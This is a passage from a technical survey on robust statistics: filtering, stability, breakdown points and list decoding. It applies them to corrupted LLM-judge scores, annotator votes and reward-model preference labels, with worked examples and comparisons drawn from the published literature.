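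Real failure rates were mostly well below that. The software couldn't read 0.6% of the judges' outputs on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, although the rate for the smallest judge reached 33% on HelpSteer 3. A developer can detect these failures and leave the judge out. Subtler failures, such as a judge that rates everything highly, are a better reason to use a median. Without corruption, the geometric median increased the error only slightly, typically by about 1% and at most by 6.4%.

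Acharya and colleagues argue that the √d penalty is small here because there are at most five attributes, and √5 is about 2.2, compared with 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Given the balance of pulls described above, that seems about right for roughly symmetric errors. Their theorem is weaker, because its error bound stays at order σ√d no matter how few judges are corrupted or how many judges there are. With five attributes and 10% corruption, this bound is about 20 times their lower bound, ignoring constants.

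The paper's case against the mean also rests on a proposition that the mean's bias is unbounded whenever any judge has a positive chance of corruption. The proof places one judge's corrupted score at a distance that grows with the size of the panel. Yet the paper defines scores as lying between 0 and a maximum K, and its appendix calls bounded scores "a given". On a 0-to-4 scale, 10% corruption can therefore bias the mean by at most 0.4 per attribute. The proposition is true for judges who may return any number, but working panels don't allow that. Adding judges still won't remove the bias, so the mean does have a weakness, but a much smaller one than the proposition suggests.

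Judges that make the same mistakes also weaken the guarantee for the geometric median. The scores of different judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on the two HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. The theorem uses a related correlation, between one judge landing near the right answer and another doing so, which was about 0.5. At that level, three judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and the lower bound on the probability of success falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. The paper's appendix states that the guarantee "degenerates" for panels this small. Adding judges would not help, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only two independent ones, and the bound needs more than four. Even with three independent judges, the main theorem guarantees its error bound with a probability of at most 31%.

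## The filtering algorithm step by step

Filtering detects the groups of corrupted points that pruning and medians miss. It finds the direction in which the data are most spread out, reduces the weight of the points farthest out in that direction, and repeats until no direction has a suspiciously large variance. If the honest data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the final weighted average has error of order σ√ε.

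### What it costs to move a mean

Suppose a share ε of the points is corrupted, and their average lies a distance L from the honest average. The corrupted points move the overall mean by εL and contribute at least ε(1 − ε)L² to the variance in that direction. So an adversary who shifts the mean by Δ adds at least Δ²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance. With ε = 1%, a shift of 0.1σ adds about σ², which could be mistaken for honest disagreement, but a shift of 0.5σ adds about 25σ².

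A computer can check all directions for this extra variance at once by finding the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The power method does this by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the covariance matrix. The vector's component along the direction of greatest variance grows fastest and soon dominates. Each multiplication takes about nd operations for n points with d coordinates.

The variance can be large even when the mean hasn't moved. If the adversary puts half of the corrupted points on each side of the mean, they increase the variance but cancel out in the mean. The filter removes them anyway, which does little harm.

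### Stability

The adversary may delete honest points as well as add his own, so the proofs need honest data that still behave well after some deletions. Diakonikolas and Kane call this property stability. Scale the data so that the honest variance is at most 1. A set S of points is (ε, δ)-stable around μ if, for every vector v of length 1 and every subset S′ containing at least a share 1 − ε of S,

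1. the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ is between −δ and δ, and
2. the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The first condition is resilience again. The second adds that deletions can't change the variance much either. For Gaussian data and ε = 5%, deleting the top 5% in one direction moves the mean most, by 0.109. Deleting the 5% of points farthest from the mean, in either direction, changes the variance most, lowering it from 1 to 0.76. Both changes are within the limits for δ = 0.11.

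If all we know about the honest data is that their variance is bounded, δ is of order √ε, and the second condition only keeps the variance below some constant. Diakonikolas and Kane say that a large enough sample from such a distribution is stable with high probability. A textbook chapter, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, makes the weaker claim that the sample contains a stable subset with at least a 1 − ε fraction of its points, and notes that the full sample may not be stable. For example, suppose each honest point in 100 dimensions is zero, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it lies at distance 1,000 in a random direction. The variance is exactly 1 in every direction. A sample of 10,000 points has a 63% chance of containing at least one distant point, and a single one raises the sample variance in its direction by about 100. The weaker claim is enough for the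 filter, because the analysis can again count points outside the stable subset as corrupted.

Under stability, the largest eigenvalue of the corrupted data's covariance certifies how accurate the data's mean is. If the eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, the mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of μ. The proof only needs half of the second stability condition, that deletions can't lower the honest variance by much. If they could, the adversary could replace the most spread-out honest points with outliers without raising the overall variance.

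### The algorithm

Filters differ in how they remove points. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, analyse a version that lowers weights gradually:

1. Give each of the n points a weight of 1/n.
2. Compute the weighted mean μ and the weighted covariance matrix.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue λ of that matrix and its eigenvector v.
4. If λ is at most 2σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)², return μ and stop.
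5. Otherwise, give each point x the score (v · (x − μ))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − (its score)/(the highest score among points that still have weight). Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and go back to step 2.

The threshold in step 4 is 2.06σ² for ε = 1% and 2.35σ² for ε = 5%, so the user has to supply both ε and σ.

### Outliers at distance 10 and at distance 2

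In one example, the honest points in a large 100-dimensional sample are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. An adversary places 5% of the sample at a single point, at distance 10 from the honest mean. Honest points also lie about 10 from that mean, so distance from it does not distinguish them from the adversary's points.

The outliers shift the mean by 0.5. The variance in their direction is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7, well above the threshold of 2.35, so the filter starts removing weight. Each outlier is 9.5 from the shifted mean and scores 9.5² = 90.25. An honest point scores 1.25 on average, with 1 from the spread of the honest points and 0.25 from the shift in the mean. Weighted by their 5% share of the data, the outliers contribute 4.51 of the total of 5.7, or 79%.

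The outliers all share the highest score, so they lose all their weight in the first round. The honest points lose 1.4% of their weight on average. Those on the side away from the outliers lose slightly more, so the new mean is off by 0.011. No direction now has a variance much above 1, so the filter stops.

If the outliers are at distance 2 instead, the variance in their direction is only 1.14 and the filter stops immediately, with the mean off by 0.1. Stopping is right because the outliers account for only 16% of the total score, so another round would remove over five times as much weight from honest points as from corrupted ones. The attack would be hard to detect anyway. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, chance alone brings the largest sample variance to about 1.21, and the sampling error of the mean is about 0.1, as large as the shift the outliers cause.

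The errors below leave out sampling error.

| Distance of outliers | Shift in the plain mean | Largest variance | Outliers' share of the score | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 16% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.14 | 53% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2.66 | 61% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.70 | 79% | 0.01 |

An adversary who puts all his points in one place therefore does best just below the threshold, at a distance of about 5.4, where he shifts the mean by 0.27. More dimensions don't help him. In 10,000 dimensions, he could put his points at distance 100 without their distance looking unusual, which would shift the plain mean by 5. But the variance in that direction would be 476, so the filter would remove all his points in one round.

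### Why the filter removes more corrupted weight than honest weight

Assume that honest points make up a share 1 − ε of the dataset, with ε below one half, and that their variance is at most σ² in every direction. The filter removes weight from honest points in every round, so the proof has to show that it never removes too much. Zhu and colleagues do this by showing that each round removes at least as much weight from corrupted points as from honest ones.

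Suppose the claim has held in every round so far. The corrupted points started with a total weight of ε, so they have lost at most ε, and the honest points have lost no more than that. The honest points therefore keep at least 1 − 2ε of the original weight. The corrupted points' share of the remaining weight, which we call b, is still at most ε, because they started as a minority and have lost at least as much weight as the honest points.

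The total score, weighted by the current weights, equals λ, the variance along v. The honest points' part of it is

(1 − b) × (variance of the weighted honest points along v) + (1 − b) × r²,

where r is the distance along v between the weighted honest mean and the overall mean.

The variance in this expression is at most (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times σ², which is close to σ² when ε is small. No honest point's weight has increased, and at least 1 − 2ε of the original 1 − ε honest weight remains, so each honest point's share of the honest weight has grown by at most that factor.

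To bound r, imagine deleting all the corrupted weight. This deletes a share b of the data and moves the mean by r along v. The bound on what deletions can do to a mean gives r² ≤ λb/(1 − b), so (1 − b)r² is at most bλ, which is at most ελ. Together,

honest part of the score ≤ σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) + ελ.

This is below λ/2 whenever λ is above 2σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)², which is the threshold in step 4. Each point loses weight in proportion to its current weight times its score. So whenever the filter doesn't stop, corrupted points lose more weight in that round than honest points do, and the claim holds for the next round. In the example with outliers at distance 10, the inequality guarantees the outliers at least 76% of the score, and their actual share is 79%.

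The algorithm terminates because each round removes all the weight of the highest-scoring point. The total weight removed never exceeds 2ε, so the filter runs for at most 2εn rounds, or 1,000 rounds for 10,000 points at ε = 5%. It usually takes far fewer, but an adversary can slow it down. If he moves one of his points to distance 1,000, that point's score is about a million, and the outliers at distance 10 lose only about 0.01% of their weight in the first round. The filter deletes the distant point and then has to run again on the rest.

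When the filter stops, two deletions connect its answer to the honest mean. Deleting the remaining corrupted weight from the final data moves the mean by at most σ√(2ε)/(1 − 2ε), because the largest variance is now below the threshold. The weighted honest points that are left are the original ones with a share of at most ε/(1 − ε) deleted, which accounts for at most σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) more. The error is therefore at most

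σ√(2ε)/(1 − 2ε) + σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)),

which is 0.25σ at ε = 1% and 0.59σ at ε = 5%. The number of coordinates doesn't appear.

This is the distance to the mean of the honest points that the adversary left in place. A strong adversary has also removed some honest points, and allowing for that raises the bounds to about 0.35σ and 0.83σ. At 1% contamination, searching through every large subset of the data would guarantee 0.24σ, which is somewhat better than the filter's guarantee, but that search is too slow to run in practice.

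At 5% contamination, the filter's worst-case guarantee is too loose to be useful in the 100-dimensional example, where even the plain mean was off by only 0.5. It becomes useful in higher dimensions. At 10,000 dimensions, the same attack moves the plain mean by 5, but the filter's bound is unchanged.

### Where the method came from

Two groups independently published the first efficient algorithms in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart introduced the filter and a slower method based on convex programming. Lai, Rao and Vempala introduced a method that repeatedly halves the number of dimensions.

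The halving method first deletes extreme outliers, after which the variances in all directions add up to little more than d. At least half of the eigenvector directions must then have a variance close to 1, and the plain mean is reliable in those directions. The algorithm keeps the mean there, projects the data onto the remaining directions and repeats, which takes about seven halvings in 100 dimensions. For Gaussian data, its error is larger than the filter's by a factor of order √log d, which is about 2.1 for 100 dimensions and 3.7 for a million. This is small compared with the √d factor for a coordinate-wise median.

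Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of looking for outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier research on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted examples. The rule in that research deleted points outright and left an error that grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Later researchers in the same area lowered the points' weights instead, but if their rule were used to estimate a mean, the error would still depend on the dimension.

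### Deleting points outright

Deleting points is simpler than tracking weights, but which points to delete depends on what the statistician knows about the honest data. If the honest data are Gaussian with known covariance, very few honest points lie far out in any direction. Diakonikolas and Kane's filter finds a cutoff beyond which there are several times as many points as a Gaussian would produce, and deletes everything past it. Fewer than a third of the deleted points are honest. Knowing the covariance also allows a lower stopping threshold, 1 plus a multiple of ε log(1/ε), which reduces the error to order ε√log(1/ε).

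The constants in this rule set the cutoff very high. With 5% corruption, it is always at least 7.9 standard deviations from the mean. The outliers at distance 8 in the worked example are only 7.6 from the shifted mean, so the rule would never delete them, even though they raise the variance to 4. The same problem arose when Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) implemented the 2016 filter directly for *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. In realistic scenarios, the filter often removed no outliers.

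If we only know a bound on the variance, honest points may have heavy tails, so we can't choose a cutoff by comparing the data with a Gaussian tail. In this case, Diakonikolas and colleagues choose the cutoff at random. They draw a number between 0 and 1, with larger numbers more likely, multiply it by the largest distance from the mean along v, and delete every point at least that far out. A point half as far out as the farthest one is deleted with probability 1/4, and a point a tenth as far out with probability 1/100. These probabilities equal the fractions of weight that the gradual version would remove from the same points, so the two methods remove the same amount on average.

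A single draw can still remove many honest points. In the worked example, the cutoff is 1.9 or less in 4% of draws, and the filter then deletes at least 9% of the honest points along with the outliers. The proof accounts for such draws and guarantees success with probability 2/3. It also uses a stopping threshold of 9σ², so the version of the filter covered by the proof would have stopped on the worked example without removing anything. Lowering the weights gradually is deterministic, and Zhu and colleagues' analysis allows a much lower threshold.

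Diakonikolas and Kane nevertheless favour the random cutoff in practice. Gradual reweighting may actually need a number of rounds proportional to εn, while a random cutoff tends to delete many points at once. On real datasets with planted outliers, the random cutoff usually finished in a small, constant number of rounds. They also argue that its higher chance of failure has a benefit, because draws that delete too many honest points are balanced by draws that do better than the theory guarantees.

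Another filter is random and needs only stability. It gives a score of zero to all but the top share ε of the points. With outliers at distance 10, those top points are exactly the outliers, so the filter would delete no honest points.

### Convex programs, sum-of-squares and faster filters

The convex programming method of 2016 searches directly for weights that give no point more than 1/((1 − ε)n) and no direction a large variance. The mean changes with the weights, so the variance isn't a convex function of them. The method therefore holds the mean fixed at its current value, which makes the variance linear in the weights. If the current weights give too much variance in some direction, this linear function separates them from the weights that are uniform over the untouched honest points. The ellipsoid algorithm, an older procedure, uses such separations repeatedly to shrink the region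 where acceptable weights can be. The method works for any stable set and takes polynomial time, but it is slow.

Zhu and colleagues explain why such different algorithms all succeed. They treat the problem as choosing weights to minimize the largest variance. This problem isn't convex, so an algorithm that makes small improvements may stop at a solution that isn't the best. For ε below 1/3, though, any solution that no small change improves has a largest variance within a factor of (1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)² of the best possible, which is 1.25 at ε = 5%. The score in step 5 is the gradient of the variance with the mean held fixed, so the filter is a form of gradient descent.

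For harder problems, such as estimating the mean and covariance together, this no longer holds, and some solutions have arbitrarily large error. Zhu and colleagues filter on fourth powers of the projections instead of squares. The worst direction for fourth powers is hard to find, so they use a sum-of-squares relaxation, which replaces the direction with something easier to compute. Under a stronger assumption about the honest data, the error in the mean falls to order ε^(3/4). But the required sample size grows as d²/ε², or about 4 million points for 100 dimensions at ε = 5%, before logarithmic factors. The relaxation also requires solving semidefinite programs, a class of matrix optimization problems. Diakonikolas and colleagues reported in 2017 that solvers couldn't handle the ones proposed for related robust problems beyond about a hundred dimensions.

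For Gaussian data under Huber contamination, a more elaborate filter reaches the optimal error of order ε, without the logarithmic factor. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, it keeps filtering as long as many directions have excess variance. When only a few such directions remain, it searches them by brute force and uses the plain mean in all the others.

The ordinary filter is fast if it needs few rounds. Each round takes about nd log d operations, or around 5 million for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. At that size, even 1,000 rounds would be manageable on a laptop. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, a round takes about 90 billion operations, and the worst case at ε = 1% is 20,000 rounds. An adversary can force many rounds by spreading the corrupted points over many directions, since each round filters along only the direction of greatest spread. Near-linear-time versions avoid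 this by scoring points in many directions at once, which keeps the total number of operations close to nd.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A point's weight depends only on the mean, the direction and the highest score in each earlier round, so a program can recompute the weight whenever it reads the point. For ten rounds, the program then stores about 20d numbers instead of the nd in the full dataset, but it has to read the data several times in each round. In a stream, where each point arrives only once, it needs new points for each round and therefore more data.

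### The 2017 experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, nobody had compared these methods experimentally before.

The experiments on estimating the mean used Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and ε = 10%. The data had 100 to 400 dimensions and 1,000 points per dimension, so the average of the honest points had an error of about 0.03 in every case. The corrupted points were designed to be hard to spot. Half of them had coordinates of 0 or 1 at random, while the honest mean was 1 in every coordinate, which put these points closer to the honest mean than most honest points were. The other half were zero except for two coordinates, one of which was sometimes 12. I calculate from these settings that this corruption moves the plain mean by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

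The filter's error was nearly the same as that of the honest points' average at every dimension. The errors of the plain mean, distance pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC (which fits many small random subsets) all grew with the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method came much closer, but the filter's error was still lower. The pattern was the same in tests with several other kinds of corruption.

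The experiments also tested covariance estimation, with ε = 5%, 10 to 100 dimensions and 200 points per dimension. The filter for this task looks for unusual fourth moments, which take so much memory that the tests could not go to higher dimensions. In the larger tests, the filter's error was about 0.0001 higher than the error from using only the honest points. For Lai, Rao and Vempala's method, the excess was between 0.1 and 2.

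The experiments used a modified version of the filter in the proofs. The team measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, and adjusted the cutoff until the filter deleted between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. They report that this adjustment improved accuracy drastically. It requires knowing ε, which the team did because they had added the corruption themselves. The honest data in the synthetic tests were Gaussian, so these tests provide little evidence about data with heavier tails.

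The last experiment used real data for the honest points. An earlier study had plotted genetic data from 1,387 Europeans along the two directions of largest variance, and the plot resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points, which made the map unrecognizable. Filtering mostly restored the map, but pruning did not. Of the other methods tested, only Lai, Rao and Vempala's produced a recognizable map, and it was somewhat more skewed than the filter's. The team judged the maps by eye because there was no correct answer to measure against.

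The filter also deleted the data of some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and the team thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers among mostly Western Europeans. That may be acceptable when drawing a map, but with human feedback the same behaviour would discard the judgements of a small group of honest annotators because they differ from everyone else's.

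## Breakdown points: how large a corrupted share can be survived

The filter's error bound rises from 0.25σ when 1% of the data are corrupted to 0.59σ when 5% are. If the data values have no upper limit, every reasonable method fails once half of them are corrupted. Most methods stop being useful well before that.

### Finite error and small error

A breakdown point measures only the corrupted share at which an estimator's error can become arbitrarily large. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half, yet 1% corruption already adds 0.81σ of error in 4,096 dimensions. An estimator that ignores the readings and always returns 60 seconds has a breakdown point of 1, because no attack can change its answer.

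*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives a less contrived example, in which an ordinary regression estimate from n points is cut off at −n and n. With enough clean data the cut-offs stop mattering, so the estimate converges to the right value. It also never breaks down, because it can't leave the range. But with a million points, an attacker may still be able to move it by a million.

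Davies and Gather therefore argue that breakdown points are worth comparing only among equivariant estimators. An estimator of the mean is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount to every data point adds that amount to the estimate. Means, medians and the filter have this property, but the constant and cut-off estimators don't.

### Why one half is the limit

No translation-equivariant estimator can survive the corruption of half the data, as an example adapted from Davies and Gather shows. Suppose the honest readings are 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3. An adversary who controls half of them can either add 1,000 to the last three or subtract 1,000 from the first three. Subtracting 1,000 from every number in the first corrupted dataset gives the second, so the estimator's answers on the two must differ by exactly 1,000. At least one of those answers is therefore 500 or more away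 from its answer on the honest data. The adversary can make the error as large as he likes by using a number larger than 1,000.

The same swap works for any honest dataset in any number of dimensions. For n points, the exact limit is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, or 501/1,001 when n = 1,001. The geometric median reaches this limit, which Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces to a 1982 paper by David Donoho.

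Davies and Gather call the link between breakdown and equivariance fragile. If one of the shifted readings were 1.51 instead of 1.5, the two halves would no longer be exact copies, and one could design an equivariant estimator that always picks the right half of that dataset. Rousseeuw replies that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one bad dataset is enough. I think he is right when there is an adversary, because an adversary can choose to make exact copies. A developer who sees two identical clouds of points 1,000 apart, and knows nothing else about where the mean should be, can only guess which cloud is the uncorrupted data.

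Stricter symmetry requirements can lower the limit. An affine-equivariant estimator also adjusts correctly when the coordinates are stretched or sheared, for example when one rating is converted from a 5-point scale to a 100-point scale. Rousseeuw proves that, for n points in general position in d dimensions, such an estimator has a breakdown point of at most ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n, as long as it stays away from the edge of the data cloud. For 1,000 points in 400 dimensions, this is 30%. The limit doesn't apply to the filter, which isn't affine-equivariant. The filter compares the variance in every direction with the same σ, so rescaling one coordinate may change its answer.

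### One third for some algorithms, one half for others

The swap limits every equivariant estimator. Algorithms that adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the largest variance can fail at a smaller corrupted share, because they may stop at a stationary point, roughly a set of weights that no small change improves. Zhu and colleagues cap each point's weight at 1/((1 − ε)n) and show that the error at a stationary point can be arbitrarily large once ε reaches one third.

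The algorithm can fail with only three points on a line. The honest points are 0 and 1, and the adversary puts the third at 1,000. With ε = 1/3, the algorithm may drop one point. The best choice is to drop 1,000, which leaves a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. But if the algorithm has dropped 0 instead, the mean of the remaining points is 500.5. Both points are 499.5 from that mean, while 0 is 500.5 from it, so giving 0 a little weight would raise the variance. The algorithm therefore keeps 1 and 1,000, and the adversary can make its error arbitrarily large by moving his point farther out.

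If he corrupts less than one third of the data, he can't do this. Suppose a share ε of the data is honest and lies to the left, another share ε is corrupted and lies to the right, and the rest is honest and lies in the middle. The middle group is then larger than the corrupted group, so the mean stays close to the middle. If the corrupted points are too far out, they are farther from the mean than the honest points the algorithm dropped, and it swaps the two. At ε = 25%, the algorithm can get stuck only if the corrupted points are at most three times as far from the middle as the honest points on the left. The variance can then be up to nine times the best possible, which is exactly the worst case that Zhu and colleagues prove.

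The filter does better because it starts with equal weights. On the points 0, 1 and 1,000, the outlier has the highest score and loses all its weight in the first round. The honest points each lose about a quarter of theirs, which leaves a mean of 0.5005. If the filter started from the bad weights, 1 and 1,000 would tie for the highest score and both would lose everything. The filter can only lower weights, so it could not restore weight to the 0.

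Zhu and colleagues prove that the filter works for every ε below one half when it starts from equal weights. They suspect that a gradient method with the same starting point would too, but they prove this only for ε up to one third.

The table compares their bounds on the variance that remains. The factor for stationary points multiplies the smallest achievable variance, and the filter's factor multiplies σ². The last two columns give errors relative to the mean of the honest points that the adversary left in place.

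| Corrupted share | Stationary points: (1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)² | Filter: 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² | Filter's guaranteed error | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 | 2.81 | 0.91σ | 0.35σ |
| 25% | 9 | 6 | 2.1σ | 0.71σ |
| 40% | no guarantee | 30 | 5.9σ | 1.4σ |

At 40%, the formula for stationary points would give 9 again, but the theorem doesn't apply above one third.

The unavoidable error comes from another pair of indistinguishable cases. In both, a share ε of the data is at −s, the same share is at s and the rest is at 0. The corrupted points are the group at s in one case and the group at −s in the other, and all other points are honest. If s is as large as the variance bound allows, the two honest means are 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) apart, so no estimator can guarantee an error below half that distance.

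At 49% corruption, the unavoidable error is about 5σ and the filter's guarantee is 54σ. Zhu and colleagues cite a slow method with a guarantee of σ√(8ε/(1 − 2ε)), or 14σ. They left open whether a fast algorithm could match the slow method's order of error up to 50% corruption.

Guarantees for corrupted shares near one half are therefore of little use. In any single direction, at least 97% of honest points are within 5.9σ of their mean, so an estimate can meet the guarantee at 40% corruption and still lie outside the range of typical honest opinions. For yes-or-no votes, σ is at most 0.5, so the guarantee would allow an error of up to 2.9 in a share that must lie between 0 and 1. If the honest average gradient is shorter than 5.9σ, an estimate that meets the guarantee may point in the opposite direction to it.

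### How many votes reverse a result

A vote share can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so even the plain average of votes never breaks down in the classical sense. Davies and Gather note that a breakdown point of 1 is attainable for yes-or-no data. A more useful measure for votes is the smallest corrupted share that can change the winner.

Suppose A beats B by 550 votes to 450. Switching 50 votes from A to B produces a tie, and switching 51 reverses the result, so the reversal threshold is about 5%. In general, this threshold is the winner's share minus one half. An attacker who can only add votes must add 101, or 9.2% of the enlarged total. An attacker who can only delete votes must delete 101, or 10.1% of the original total.

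A statistically significant lead can still be fragile. If A gets 50.5% of a million honest votes, its share is ten standard errors above 50%, but an attacker can reverse the result by replacing slightly more than 0.5% of the votes.

With more than two options, the winner may change while most of the ranking stays the same. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) therefore separates the margin of victory, the number of votes needed to change the top option, from a breakdown function for the whole ranking. This function gives the smallest corrupted share that moves the consensus by at least a chosen distance, where distance is based on how many pairs of options change order. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023), the consensus is the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' own rankings. A small attack can completely reverse this consensus if voters are almost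 indifferent between all the options, but it takes a large attack to move it if they nearly all agree.

A few votes can decide which model leads a real leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between pairs of answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that deleting two votes, 0.003% of the data, replaces one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. The new leader had lost one of these votes to Vicuna-13b and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. Bradley–Terry gives such upsets almost full weight. The two votes may well have been honest, but an attacker who could delete them would have changed which model ranked first.

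### When most of the data are corrupted

When more than half the data are corrupted, no method can reliably return a single good answer, but a method may still be able to return a short list that contains one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this list-decodable learning. Corrupted points that resemble the honest ones can't bias the estimated mean much, and those that look very different form separate groups. If only 10% of the data are honest, at most ten separate groups can be as large as the honest one. The list therefore needs on the order of 1/(1 − ε) candidates, where ε is the corrupted share.

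For data with bounded covariance, the best candidate has an error of order σ/√(1 − ε), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, that is about 3σ when 90% of the data are corrupted. When most of the data are honest, the error bound stays of order σ however small ε is, so the ordinary filter is much better at 1% corruption.

Steinhardt and colleagues show that picking a candidate at random from a suitable list succeeds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)/2, which guarantees only 5% when 90% of the data are corrupted. A developer who has a few carefully checked labels can do much better. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model, and say informally that choosing among m candidates should take on the order of log m trusted points.

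For example, suppose two candidates are 20σ apart and one of them is the honest mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a trusted point lands closer to the wrong candidate with probability at most 1%. Taking a majority vote of three trusted points lowers this bound to about 0.03%. A trusted set that is far too small to estimate a long vector by itself can therefore still be large enough to choose between estimates from the untrusted data.

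The trusted points have to come from the same distribution as the honest data. A developer's own staff may give careful, honest labels and still disagree with the public about what makes a good answer. Using their labels to choose from the list would then favour the candidate closest to the staff's views. A list also doesn't help with a vote between two options, because listing both doesn't narrow the choice.

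### Getting σ or ε wrong

The filter's stopping threshold is proportional to σ² but changes little with ε when ε is small, so a wrong σ is more harmful than a wrong ε. In the earlier 100-dimensional example with 5% corruption, a single group of outliers could move the mean by at most 0.27. If the developer sets σ to 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 2.35 to 21. The adversary can then place outliers at distance 20.6 without triggering the filter, which moves the mean by 1.03.

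Setting σ too low makes the filter keep removing points after all the outliers are gone. With σ = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.59, which is below the honest variance. The filter then removes honest points, mostly those far from the mean, which biases the result if the honest data are skewed.

If the true share is 5%, assuming 20% corruption raises the threshold only to 4.4 and the largest shift a single group of outliers can cause only to 0.43. Assuming 1% lowers the threshold to 2.06. The lower threshold makes almost no difference in this example, but the proof no longer covers this case.

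*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports a similar result. With 20% of the data corrupted, most of the estimators that use an assumed corrupted share performed almost identically as that share varied from 1% to 46%. The exception was projected gradient descent, which got worse when the assumed share was too low. One of the filters removed fewer points per round when the assumed share was small, but compensated by running for more rounds.

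Theory also provides ways to do without ε. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method for converting an algorithm that needs a tight bound on ε into one that needs none, with essentially the same accuracy. A simple procedure shows how this can work when σ is known:

1. Run the estimator several times, assuming 1%, 2%, 4% corruption and so on.
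2. Around each answer, draw a ball whose radius is the guaranteed error for that assumed share.
3. Find the smallest assumed share whose ball touches every larger ball, and return the centre of its ball.

Every ball whose assumed share is at or above the true share contains the honest mean, so any two of these balls intersect. The procedure therefore never picks a share larger than the smallest one on the list that is at or above the true share. The distance from its answer to the honest mean is at most three times the radius of the ball for that smallest share.

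This doesn't work if σ is unknown as well, because a small, distant group of points could be either corruption or part of a more spread-out honest distribution. Some limit on either the spread or the corruption has to come from outside the dataset.

An unknown ε is easier to handle when the adversary is less powerful. Under mean-shift contamination, the adversary can move the centre of the distribution that each corrupted point comes from, but the point keeps its ordinary Gaussian noise. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives an algorithm for this model that tolerates an unknown corrupted share up to nearly one half. Its error can shrink to zero as the sample grows. However, the required sample size includes a term exponential in one over the squared error, so halving the error raises that term to the fourth power.

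### A good estimate with an unknown error

A developer who doesn't know ε can get a good estimate and still have no idea how good it is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study this problem for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and Huber contamination of at most 5%. An efficient algorithm can estimate the mean with an error of order √(d/n) + ε whether or not it knows ε. But suppose the developer also wants a confidence set, a region that contains the true mean with, say, 95% probability. If ε is known, the width of the smallest such region is of the same order as the error. If it is unknown, the width is of order

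1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

The first term shrinks extremely slowly as n/d grows, even when the data are clean. To halve it, the developer has to raise n/d to the fourth power, for example from a thousand points per coordinate to a trillion. If the developer knew ε, four times as much data would halve the sampling term.

Even when the data are clean, the confidence set has to allow for 5% of them being fake. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A mix of 95% honest readings centred at 0.02 and 5% fakes chosen to make up the difference would look almost the same. The two explanations differ only for readings more than 2.6 standard deviations above 0, or about one reading in 200. If the honest readings are centred at 0.01 instead, the explanations differ only beyond 5.1 standard deviations, or about one reading in seven million. Ruling out ever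 smaller shifts therefore takes an enormous amount of data.

Computing the smallest confidence set is also infeasible in high dimensions, because the construction checks every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that limits the extra width to order 1/√m, using data and time that grow as d to a power proportional to m. Halving the extra width therefore multiplies the exponent by four. They also prove that no algorithm in the statistical query framework can do substantially better.

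## Learning a reward model from corrupted preference labels

The estimators described so far work on vectors, but a preference label only records which of two responses won. To turn a label into a vector, suppose that each response has d features and that its reward is the sum of those features weighted by θ. For a comparison of A with B, the feature difference x is A's features minus B's, so the reward gap is θ · x. The label o is +1 if the annotator preferred A and −1 if they preferred B. Under Bradley–Terry, the recorded label has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−o θ · x)). In a neural reward model, the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. They change during training, but most of the theory treats them as fixed.

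### How far flipped labels can move the fit

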